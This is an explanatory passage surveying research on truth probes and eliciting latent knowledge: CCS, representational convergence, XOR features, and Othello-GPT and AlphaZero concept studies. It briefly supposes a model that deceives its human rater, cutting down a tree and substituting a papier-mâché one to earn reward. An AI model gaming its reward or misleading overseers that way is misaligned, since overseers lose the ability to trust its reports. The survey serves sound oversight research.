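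Burns asked Christiano for a specific difference between truth and sentiment. One possible difference is where the answer comes from. The sentiment of a review depends mostly on its words, and nearly every review gives the model practice in judging it. Whether a bridge will survive depends on steel, soil and shaking, which the model may describe in quite different terms. The observation that features are directions also has exceptions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a growing body of research in which concepts are curved, multidimensional shapes, and argues that tools which look only for straight lines fit them badly. An answer that depends on a curved concept could still lie along a line, but it might not.

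### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that text prediction may not teach a model what is actually a tree, but it also suggests that some abstractions may be universal. If so, "actually a tree" would be useful within the model's own description of the world, or easy to derive from it. The post still predicts that the model's concepts will move further from ours as it becomes more capable.

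The best-known evidence for universal concepts comes from Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They argued that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the idea that images and texts are partial views of the same world, and that better models recover more of that world.

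A common test gives one model a set of pictures and another model their captions. For each item, researchers find its ten nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the ten other items with the closest activations, and count how many appear on both lists. If a picture of a dog and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, the overlap for that item is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that larger and better models tended to overlap more.

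Work from 2026 has made the result look narrower. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with this kind of neighbour measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that chance correlations may explain part of the apparent agreement, and offers the more modest reading that models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but considers the Platonic interpretation unclear and unmotivated. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that most of the tests used static images and text, leaving models that predict the effects of actions largely unexplored.

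The choice of measure matters for a truth probe because two models can have perfect nearest-neighbour overlap even when a linear probe works on only one of them. Suppose both models group the same statements into three tight clusters, one true and two false. In the first model, the clusters sit at the corners of a triangle, and a straight line can separate the true cluster from the false ones. In the second, they lie in a row with the true cluster in the middle, and no straight line can separate it. In both models, every statement's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster, so they can be the same statements.

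Agreement on all the distances would be much more encouraging, because one model's space would then be a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other's, and a truth direction in one would have a counterpart in the other. Some results point this way. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes earlier work that translated between different models' representations using only their geometry, without any matched examples. The paper tries the same with brain scans of different people, using rotations.

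Even if the same alignment without labels worked between people and a superhuman model, it could only match distinctions that both make. Engineers who can't tell which bridges will survive don't separate those bridges from the others in their own heads, so nothing on the human side matches the model's answer. Convergence could show that the model has our concept of a bridge without identifying the direction that encodes which bridges will stand.

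There are also theoretical arguments for shared concepts. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. It proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's variable must be a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable must be recoverable from separate parts of the observations, and it must account for what those parts have in common. For example, we can measure the temperature of a gas with a thermometer in either half of its container, and once we know the temperature, examining one half helps us little in predicting the other. The proofs also cover small departures from these conditions.

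Whether a bridge has collapsed should qualify, because many different photographs would show it. That is some reason to expect a model that predicts photographs to have a concept close to ours. However, a superhuman model by definition doesn't make the same predictions as people. The theorem also guarantees only that a function exists, not that it is simple, so Christiano's question about decoding remains open even where the theorem applies.

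Eisenstat (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to the summary of the theory in *Elementary condensation*, any two agents who organise the same data well enough will agree on its concepts. The messy mismatches that most worry Christiano and colleagues are cases where a network predicts well but does not organise its knowledge well enough for this result to apply.

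### Training that demands an answer in words

There is a more mundane reason to expect a clean answer. A language model eventually has to produce a word, and the way it does so is linear. Its last step gives each possible word a score, which is a weighted sum of the final activations h. Writing u for the weights that belong to a word,

log [P("Yes") / P("No")] = (u_Yes − u_No) · h.

So one direction in the final activations encodes which of the two answers the model is about to favour. If training has made those answers correct, that direction is a truth direction for those questions, however strange the concepts the model used to reach its answers. This is also why Christiano wasn't surprised that CCS could compete with prompting. But the direction is only guaranteed to encode what the model is about to output, and people want a probe for cases where that output may be wrong.

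*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the truth direction was highly similar before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A direction taken from one version of a model could be used to steer the other. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. These results give little support to the idea that training in question answering leads a model to store a clean answer internally as well as output one. They come mainly from versions of Llama and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters, tested on simple statements such as which country a city is in.

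In these models, then, learning to predict text had already produced the direction, and training them to be assistants preserved it. However, post-training may have changed how they represent facts. When Du and colleagues copied fact-carrying activations from the original model into the post-trained one, it almost always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. This suggests that post-training had developed new representations of facts that the original model could not use.

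Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions or answers, now makes up much of the training of the most capable models, but it doesn't have to pull them away from human terms. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a version aimed at truthful answers. On questions that almost no method could answer, the models trained this way gave few false answers, while other methods produced many. This training strengthens the link between what a model knows and what it says, but only where someone can check the answer.

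*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that a training objective cannot depend directly on variables hidden from the developers. But developers can eventually observe things they don't know today. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that no mathematician could prove, and an earthquake will eventually show whether a bridge can withstand it. Training can therefore reward superhuman answers to such questions in human language.

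The link is weaker where the only check is a person's approval. In the comments on *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a commenter suggested that a model rewarded for cutting down a tree on request would have to learn what "tree" refers to in the real world. The post's author replied that the model could still fool the person giving the reward, for instance by cutting down the tree and putting a papier-mâché one in its place.

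Christiano's greatest concern about Burns's proposal was Worry 2, especially for models whose beliefs are no longer anchored by human text. For this reason he wanted to know whether methods like CCS would work on programs that play Go, which become superhuman without training on any true sentences. A model that starts from human text and then practises on tasks stays partly anchored, particularly if it reasons in words. The anchor could weaken if success depends only on results and the model can do its intermediate work in any form. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which several models cooperate by exchanging internal states instead of sentences. These states need not correspond to claims a person could read.

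## How can a probe miss an answer the activations contain?

Suppose a capable model works out whether each new bridge will survive an earthquake and stores the answer in its activations. Whether a linear probe finds the answer depends on how the model's way of storing answers varies from one subject to another. A toy model of the activations lets us calculate when the probe succeeds.

Each question belongs to a context c, such as steel bridges or concrete bridges. Let s be +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Let u_c be the direction, a vector of length 1, along which the model stores answers in that context. After normalisation, the activations for the two texts of a contrast pair are

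x+ = s·u_c/2 and x− = −s·u_c/2,

plus random noise. Subtracting one from the other leaves s·u_c, so the sign carries the answer. A probe with direction w, also of length 1, answers "Yes" when w · (x+ − x−) is above zero. The noise in that number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Every context has equally many questions, and half of the correct answers in each are "Yes".

### One direction or many

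If the model uses the same direction u in every context, the best probe is u itself. The signal is then 1 or −1, and the probe errs only when noise shifts the signal more than two standard deviations toward the wrong answer, so it gets 97.7% of the questions right. A probe fitted to steel bridges works equally well on concrete ones.

Now suppose that k contexts each have their own direction, all at right angles to one another. A probe along the steel direction is accurate for steel bridges and guesses about all the others. But the sum of the k directions works everywhere, because a "Yes" in any context pushes it up. The sum has length √k, so the probe and its signal are

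w = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ)/√k and w · u_c = 1/√k.

| Contexts | Signal | Signal divided by noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 84.1% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 69.1% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 59.9% |

The probe gets worse because it picks up noise from all k directions, although only one carries the answer to any given question. Spreading the answer out therefore makes a linear probe less accurate but not useless, and the size of the loss depends on the noise. If the noise is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the probe for 16 contexts still gets 99.4% right.

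Overlap between the directions also raises the probe's accuracy. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If every pair of 16 directions has a cosine of 0.25, the probe's signal is 0.54, compared with 0.25 when they are all at right angles. With the original noise of 0.5, its accuracy is then 86.2%. At this level of overlap, accuracy stays above 84.1% however many contexts there are, because the directions all share a common part.

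### The signs that CCS cannot choose

The sum works only if every direction has the right sign. Labels make this easy, but CCS doesn't use them. Suppose it finds a probe that classifies true and false correctly for steel bridges but swaps them for concrete bridges. The two activations in each pair still give opposite sums, so p(x+) and p(x−) add up to one and the consistency term is zero. Larger weights can make the confidence term arbitrarily small. If the weighted sums are 5 and −5, the term is about 0.00004.

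If we ignore the noise, every combination ±u₁ ± u₂ … ± uₖ can drive the CCS loss to zero. The loss compares only the two texts of one pair, and no pair contains both a steel bridge and a concrete one, so it doesn't reward a probe for treating steel and concrete bridges alike.

Four contexts allow 16 combinations of signs, or 8 if a probe and its mirror image count as one. One of the eight is right in all four contexts (100% accuracy), four are right in three and backwards in one (75%), and three are right in two and backwards in two (50%). A solution picked at random therefore averages 68.75%, even if someone has chosen the better of its two readings. With 16 contexts there are 32,768 solutions, and the average falls to 59.8%.

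Looking for the direction of greatest variance doesn't solve this. If the contexts are equally common, the activations vary equally along each context's direction. If 40% of the questions are about steel and 20% about each of three other materials, the method finds the steel direction and performs at chance on the rest, for an overall accuracy of about 70%.

Overlap between the directions can help. In the example of 16 directions with cosines of 0.25, the correct sum has more than six times the variance of any direction at right angles to it, ignoring noise, so a method that looks for high variance will find it. But if the directions for steel and concrete happen to point partly in opposite ways, the same method will favour the wrong signs.

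Labels fix the signs only in contexts that people can label. Suppose people can label bridges made of steel, concrete and timber, but not bridges made of a new composite, and the model represents its answers about composite bridges along a separate direction. Fitting a probe to the labels would give it no reliable weight on that direction, so its answers about composite bridges would be no better than guesses. CCS fitted to the composite bridges would find the direction but not which end means "Yes", so its answers would be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. People could tell which after learning the fate of a few composite bridges. Burns and colleagues' check with "and" might also settle it, if the model handles "and" correctly in that context.

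### How many truth-like directions?

Burns expected GPT-n to represent only a few truth-like features consistently, such as what is true and what a person would say. He usually imagined needing one to three bits of information to pick out the right one. Even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, didn't seem very different to him.

A commenter on his post thought that the number of candidates could be astronomically larger. The commenter imagined a network in which each fact has its own entry in the activations, set to 1 when a text states the fact and −1 when a text denies it. Any list of 1s and −1s, one per entry, is then a direction that gives opposite values to each fact and its denial. With d entries there are 2^d such directions, because the sign problem arises separately for each fact, as if each were its own context.

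The commenter didn't expect real networks to store facts one by one, but thought they might store them in groups, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. If truth later became useful to a network, it could select the right combination of existing groups instead of building a new circuit. A hundred groups would allow 2⁹⁹ combinations, about 6 × 10²⁹, counting each combination and its opposite as one.

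Another commenter objected that a network can't have exponentially many features, because the number of features can grow at most linearly with the number of parameters. The first replied that "feature" here meant only a direction with a low CCS loss. Both claims can be true, because the network has to compute and store only the hundred groups, while a probe can add them up in exponentially many ways. The number of combinations matters for CCS because it searches over them.

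The problem is also easier than the number of combinations suggests. Choosing among 2⁹⁹ combinations takes 99 bits, and one labelled example from each group is enough to choose all the signs if the noise is low. The difficulty is with groups in which nobody can label an example.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger looked for multiple truth-like directions in real models. He ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly across runs. On UnifiedQA, for example, the first probe got 92% and the second 91%. Roger concluded that picking the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information.

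But these probes may all be detecting the same answer. In the small model with a single direction u, a probe can be accurate without pointing exactly along u. Twenty directions at right angles to one another can each have a cosine of 0.22 with u, and if the noise is 0.1, each gets 98.7% right. Another of Roger's results fits this explanation. When he removed the single direction from the average false activation to the average true one, both CCS and labelled probes fell to chance accuracy.

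Burns replied that he cared about how many of the directions were functionally different, and that he would treat directions as equivalent if they sorted statements into roughly the same two groups. By that standard, two combinations that differ in sign for half of the contexts count as different, because they would disagree on half of the questions. The first two UnifiedQA probes are close, since probes that are 92% and 91% accurate can disagree on at most 17% of the questions. But this limit applies only to the questions Roger tested, all of which people could answer. The same probes could disagree much more on superhuman questions.

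### When the sign flips with the context

Now suppose the model uses a single direction u for all bridges, but "Yes" points one way along u for steel and the opposite way for concrete. Let g be +1 for steel and −1 for concrete. The difference between the two activations is then s·g·u, where s·g is the product of the answer and the context.

A probe along u has a low CCS loss because the two texts in each pair give opposite values. It classifies every steel bridge correctly and every concrete bridge incorrectly, or the reverse, so its accuracy is 50% if half the bridges are steel. If 80% are steel and the probe gets those right, its accuracy is 80%, and the failure is easy to mistake for ordinary error.

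Labels can no longer fix the probe, because concrete and steel share one direction and correcting the sign for one makes the other wrong. With separate directions, someone who knew the answers could correct the sign for concrete without affecting steel.

The model presumably also stores the context, which is the material the text is about. In the following table, the first entry of each activation is the context and the second is the product.

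| Bridge | Correct answer | "Yes" text | "No" text | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Yes | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Steel | No | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Concrete | Yes | (−1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Concrete | No | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The product of the two entries of the "Yes" text is positive exactly when the answer is "Yes", so the activations contain the answer. But the difference between the pair's activations is the same for a steel bridge that will stand and a concrete bridge that will fall. Subtraction cancels the context, so no probe on the difference, linear or nonlinear, can tell the two bridges apart. The average of the pair keeps the context but loses the answer, so a probe needs the information in both the difference and the average.

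Something similar could happen with the word "not". A model might store whether a city and a country match, and separately whether the sentence contains "not". The sentence is true if exactly one of these holds. A probe fitted only to sentences without "not" could learn to detect matches and would then get negated sentences backwards. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a real example of a hidden context, in which linear probes failed to read the colours of the discs from a network trained on the board game Othello until researchers described the board differently.

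### Translations that add and translations that compare

The same distinction separates two examples of translation in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In one, the predictor tracks every point in space separately. A probe can give "diamond here" a weight of 1 at every point inside the vault and 0 at every point outside, then add up the results. This translation is linear even if it involves a million points.

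In the other example, Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that determines whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. This rule is much shorter, but no linear probe can apply it. If the variables are a and b, each either 1 or −1, the probe needs αa + βb + γ to be positive when they are equal and negative when they differ. The equal cases require α + β + γ and −α − β + γ to be positive, and adding them shows that γ must be positive. The unequal cases require α − β + γ and −α + β + γ to be negative, and adding those shows that γ must also be negative, which is impossible.

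A linear probe may therefore be unable to compute a short translation, even though it can compute some very long ones. On the equality test, it can get at most three of the four combinations right, which is 75% accuracy if they are equally common.

How a model arranges its concepts also affects which questions a probe can answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle. If the days are evenly spaced in a plane, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but no line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. The survey distinguishes the strong claim that networks represent all features as directions from the weak claim that they represent some features that way. Evidence for the circle counts against the strong claim. The weak claim has a lot of support,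 but as the survey notes, finding a direction for one feature doesn't justify assuming that another has one too. For example, finding a direction for sentiment is little evidence that the model has one for whether a bridge will stand.

Even a linear translation may fail in practice if it has to add up too much noise. Suppose the value at each of a million points in the vault is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A linear probe that sums these values has noise of 100 against a signal of 1, so it is right only 50.2% of the time. A nonlinear rule that checks whether any value is above 0.6 would be wrong about once in a thousand times.

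*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Features are linearly represented if the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. They are linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activations can recover those values. In the vault, the features are linearly represented, but the noise prevents a weighted sum from recovering them. The paper considers networks that store many more features than they have neurons, with only a few features active at once, so the main source of noise is interference from other features. The published version proves that the number of neurons needed for linear decoding grows almost with the square of the number of active features, while the number needed for nonlinear decoding grows roughly in proportion to it. A model could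 therefore store its answers in far fewer neurons than a linear probe would need to read them. But if a later layer has to use many of those answers through weighted sums, it is useful for them to stay linearly accessible.

### Networks that compute the combination themselves

The network can multiply the answer by the context, which a linear probe can't do, and it might store the result along another direction. The probe would then only have to read that direction. Logicians call such a combination an exclusive-or. It is true when exactly one of two features is present, so it is the opposite of the equality test.

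Marks expected to refute Rohin Shah's claim that language models often make exclusive-ors linearly readable when he tested it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). He used LLaMA-2-13B and 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not". He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the others. A linear probe could detect with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared in a text, although a model has no obvious use for that information. Probes were similarly accurate for every other exclusive-or he tried.

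This is encouraging when the sign flips with the context. If the model also stores the exclusive-or of the material and the flipped answer, that undoes the flip, and a linear probe trained on labelled examples can find the true answer.

It is less encouraging for CCS, because normalisation can leave exclusive-ors in place. Marks separately normalised the statements with "not" and those without it, subtracting each group's average. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still read the exclusive-or of "not" with "Alice". CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts in the same way, and leaves combinations of that difference with other features.

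Farquhar and colleagues added one irrelevant word, such as "banana", to half of their prompts and another, such as "shed", to the rest. CCS often learned to detect which word was present. The word alone can't satisfy the CCS loss, because both texts of a pair contain it. But suppose the model has a feature that is on for "positive" with "banana" and for "negative" with "shed", and off for the other two combinations. In every pair, this feature is on in one text and off in the other, as truth would be. A commenter on Marks's post observed that truth is also an exclusive-or in a contrast pair, since it depends on whether the appended answer matches the correct one. CCS therefore can't exclude such combinations in general without excluding truth.

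*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* removes the distraction by sorting pairs into clusters by their averages, which retain the irrelevant word but not the answer, and normalising each cluster separately. Within the "banana" cluster, the distracting feature is on in every "positive" text, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it. On film reviews with Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of the top principal component from 51% to 81%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on labels. By design, the method leaves in place any combination of the context with truth. Within one cluster, such a combination is the same as truth or its exact opposite, so one still has to determine which sign to use in each cluster.

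How generally models store exclusive-ors is less clear. One commenter on Marks's post tried to reproduce the result with a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes got over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their exclusive-or, which is no better than a linear probe can do when the model hasn't computed the combination. Another commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that a network can't store every exclusive-or of a large set of features. If the features can occur in any combination, making all the exclusive-ors of n features linearly readable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features. A model might therefore undo a flip that depends on one prominent context but fail to undo one that depends on many at once.

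*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) offers an explanation of why exclusive-ors appear without an obvious use. Newgas trained small networks to detect which pairs of inputs were on together, with 100 inputs and usually three on at a time. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative, apparently at random. For any two inputs, this divides the neurons into four classes that respond differently. One weighted sum of the classes shows whether both inputs are on, and another gives their exclusive-or, although nobody trained the network to compute it. The circuit extends to three inputs, but the error grows quickly.

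Newgas's account also suggests why ordinary probes usually learn the simpler feature. With the rounded responses he lists, a probe needs weights of 4, 2.7, −4 and −2.7 on the four classes to read one input, and weights of 0, 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3 to read the exclusive-or. The second set is about 2.4 times as large overall. Larger weights amplify noise, and the usual methods for fitting probes penalise them. Marks's plots are consistent with this. "Not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third most variable directions in the data, while their exclusive-or began to show only from the sixth.

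The relative strength of these combinations determines how well a labelled probe carries over to new questions. Suppose some feature b is +1 throughout the training data. Truth and the product of truth and b then have the same value on every example, and the probe uses both in proportion to their signals. If b is −1 on the new questions, the product has the opposite sign from truth and pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. The table below gives the results in the small model, where truth has a signal of 1 and the noise is 0.5.

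| Signal of the product | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when b changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 71.3% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

Training accuracy rises as accuracy on new questions falls, so training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Marks found that a probe fitted to statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", but probes fitted to statements without "not" carried over less well to statements with it.

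Researchers can often prevent this by including examples with both values of b. But when people label questions from their own knowledge, one feature is the same for every question: people know the answer. A model trained on human text may learn to track this feature, since it affects what people write. If the model also combines it with truth, even a large and varied set of these labels can't separate the combination from truth. Most exclusive-ors are weak, which suggests that the resulting error would usually be small, but measuring it would require questions that people couldn't answer at first and later settled.

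## What have game-playing networks shown?

In board games, researchers can compare how people describe the board with what a network stores about it. The network learns the game without being told the human description, and a short program can compute the true position after any sequence of moves, so every label is available. Nobody can run this test on superhuman questions, because the labels aren't available.

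### Black or white?

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs on the far side of the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict a legal next move from lists of squares alone, with no information about the board, the two colours or the rule that discs flip. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

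They then fitted probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time. A probe with its own hidden layer, which can combine features nonlinearly, was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported accuracies of about 75% for linear probes and 98.7% for nonlinear ones in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

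The linear probe's 75% is little better than it would score by guessing the discs' colours. After t moves the board holds t + 4 discs, so over a 60-move game about 46% of the squares are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score 0.46 + 0.54/2, or 73%. Garg reaches a similar conclusion using a different baseline. Someone who knew which player had placed each disc, but ignored all the flips, would get 80% right, while the linear probe scored 74% in his comparison.

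The nonlinear probe's success raises the opposite worry, that the probe might be working out the board itself. Two findings count against this. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained copy of the network. Li and colleagues also showed that the trained network uses the information the probe reads. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square, then checked whether the network's top predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors (wrong or missing moves) per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment worked even for boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors against 2.59).

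So the network stored the state of the board and used it, but a linear probe could barely distinguish black pieces from white ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine or yours?

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* soon overturned this conclusion. In a project of about 20 hours, Nanda looked at individual neurons and noticed some that fired on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the opposite colours when it was even. This is a strange thing to detect in terms of colour, but it is the same pattern every time if the discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent.

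| Player to move | Disc on the square | In the network's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then m·t is +1 exactly when the disc is black. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of m and t, so no weighted sum of the two can compute it, as with the bridges whose signs flipped with the material.

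When Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to "mine, yours or empty", accuracy rose to 99.6%. Baseline accuracy barely changes with the new labels (Garg puts it at 81%), so the gain can't come from the labels being easier to predict. They also repeated the intervention in a much simpler way, turning one of "your" discs into one of "mine" by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. The average number of errors in the predicted moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10, as good as the earlier, more elaborate method.

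In hindsight, it makes sense that the network tracks discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than by colour. It predicts moves for both players, and Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour, so it needs only one set of rules instead of the two that tracking colours would require. Some of its attention heads, the parts that fetch information from earlier moves, attend to only one player's moves.

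Both sides of the argument about truth probes can cite this case. "Is this disc black?" is one of the plainest questions one can ask about a board, and before 2023 few people would have thought it reflected a particularly human way of classifying things. The network had the information needed to answer it, yet the linear probe failed. But the network's own concept did lie along a direction, people found it within days, and it was a concept they already had. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from something simpler and linear, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of the original study, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

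Olah's being right offers only limited comfort. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions", and give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. One could describe this neuron as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance. Almost any failure of a linear probe can be redescribed in this way. The claim that networks store their concepts linearly therefore has content only if the new description passes tests that the old one fails. "Mine" passed such a test when adding a single vector changed the network's moves.

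People might not have found the right description for a superhuman question. Here they had labels for every square in every position, and the hidden context was a single bit, whose turn it was. Nanda found that a linear probe fitted only to odd-numbered moves, when Black is to play, was nearly perfect on those moves, and that it worked reasonably well on the others once he reversed its output. If people could label only positions with Black to move, they would have an excellent probe for "Is this disc black?" in those positions. On White's turn it would get most discs backwards, and they could not detect the error from the labelled data.

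Othello-GPT also shows that networks don't always compute such combinations anyway. Unlike the language model that Marks tested, it evidently didn't make this exclusive-or linearly readable, since a linear probe failed to find the colours.

### How far the Othello result extends

The network stores the board linearly, and Nanda and colleagues found that it also has a direction for whether each disc had just been flipped. When they subtracted this direction, the network's predictions shifted towards those for the board without the flip (0.49 errors, against 1.69 with no intervention).

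From about the thirtieth move, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, and the probes become less accurate. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough to predict them. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network doesn't finish computing the board because it has such a rule, or uses the rule because it can't compute the board well. Either way, this is a small example of the worry that a network may not fully compute an answer it has little use for. The network still makes some use of the board late in the game, since the interventions also worked on those positions.

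The central finding has held up well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes work that found linear representations of the board even in networks with one layer and one attention head. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes similar linear coding in other games, including chess, and Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had seen "mine" and "yours" in networks that play Go. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that using a separate probe for every square ignores the distinction between squares and colours as concepts. A list of directions may therefore be an incomplete description of what the network has learned.

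In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) studied this without probes. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. On the random games, the mapped activations of GPT-2 and Bart had an average cosine similarity of about 0.93 when the researchers told the method which positions matched, and 0.91 when they didn't. This gives some support to the idea that different networks converge on the same concepts. But all seven models learned one small game with fixed rules from the same data, which leaves much less room to differ than learning about the world does.

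### Concepts that human players lacked

The concept "mine" surprised the researchers, but it is familiar to anyone who plays board games. AlphaZero is a better place to look for concepts that people don't have. This DeepMind program learned chess purely by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts.

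Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the remainder. They could not label examples of a concept that nobody knew, so they used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. The program chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and a worse one it had considered, and recorded the network's activations at each step t of both. They called these z⁺ and z⁻ and looked for a vector v such that

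v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step.

A vector like this measures something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many vectors satisfy the conditions, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which favours vectors with few nonzero entries.

The pairs resemble those used in CCS, and *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* links the study to Burns's hope that methods without labels will work on superhuman systems. But these pairs rely on AlphaZero's evaluation of which plan is better, whereas CCS relies on a logical fact about each pair. The method can therefore uncover what AlphaZero's evaluation depends on, but it doesn't show that the evaluation is right.

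Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in training by using positions in which two strong versions of the program preferred different moves. They also checked where new concepts were likely to be. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. The raw inputs spanned 728 and 730 respectively, so the difference isn't due to more varied positions in AlphaZero's games. The gap is about 5%, which suggests that most of what the network represents also comes up in human games.

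The researchers then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested whether a concept was novel. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the main directions in human games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better than the human ones, however many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

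Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and moved on to new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
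| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on three and fell on two. The study was small and had no comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players at this level are less prone to that. They call the result a proof of concept.

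One puzzle illustrates a concept the players were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first put it on a more exposed square, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence around Black's king and makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common, so a person can apparently begin to use a concept that nobody has stated.

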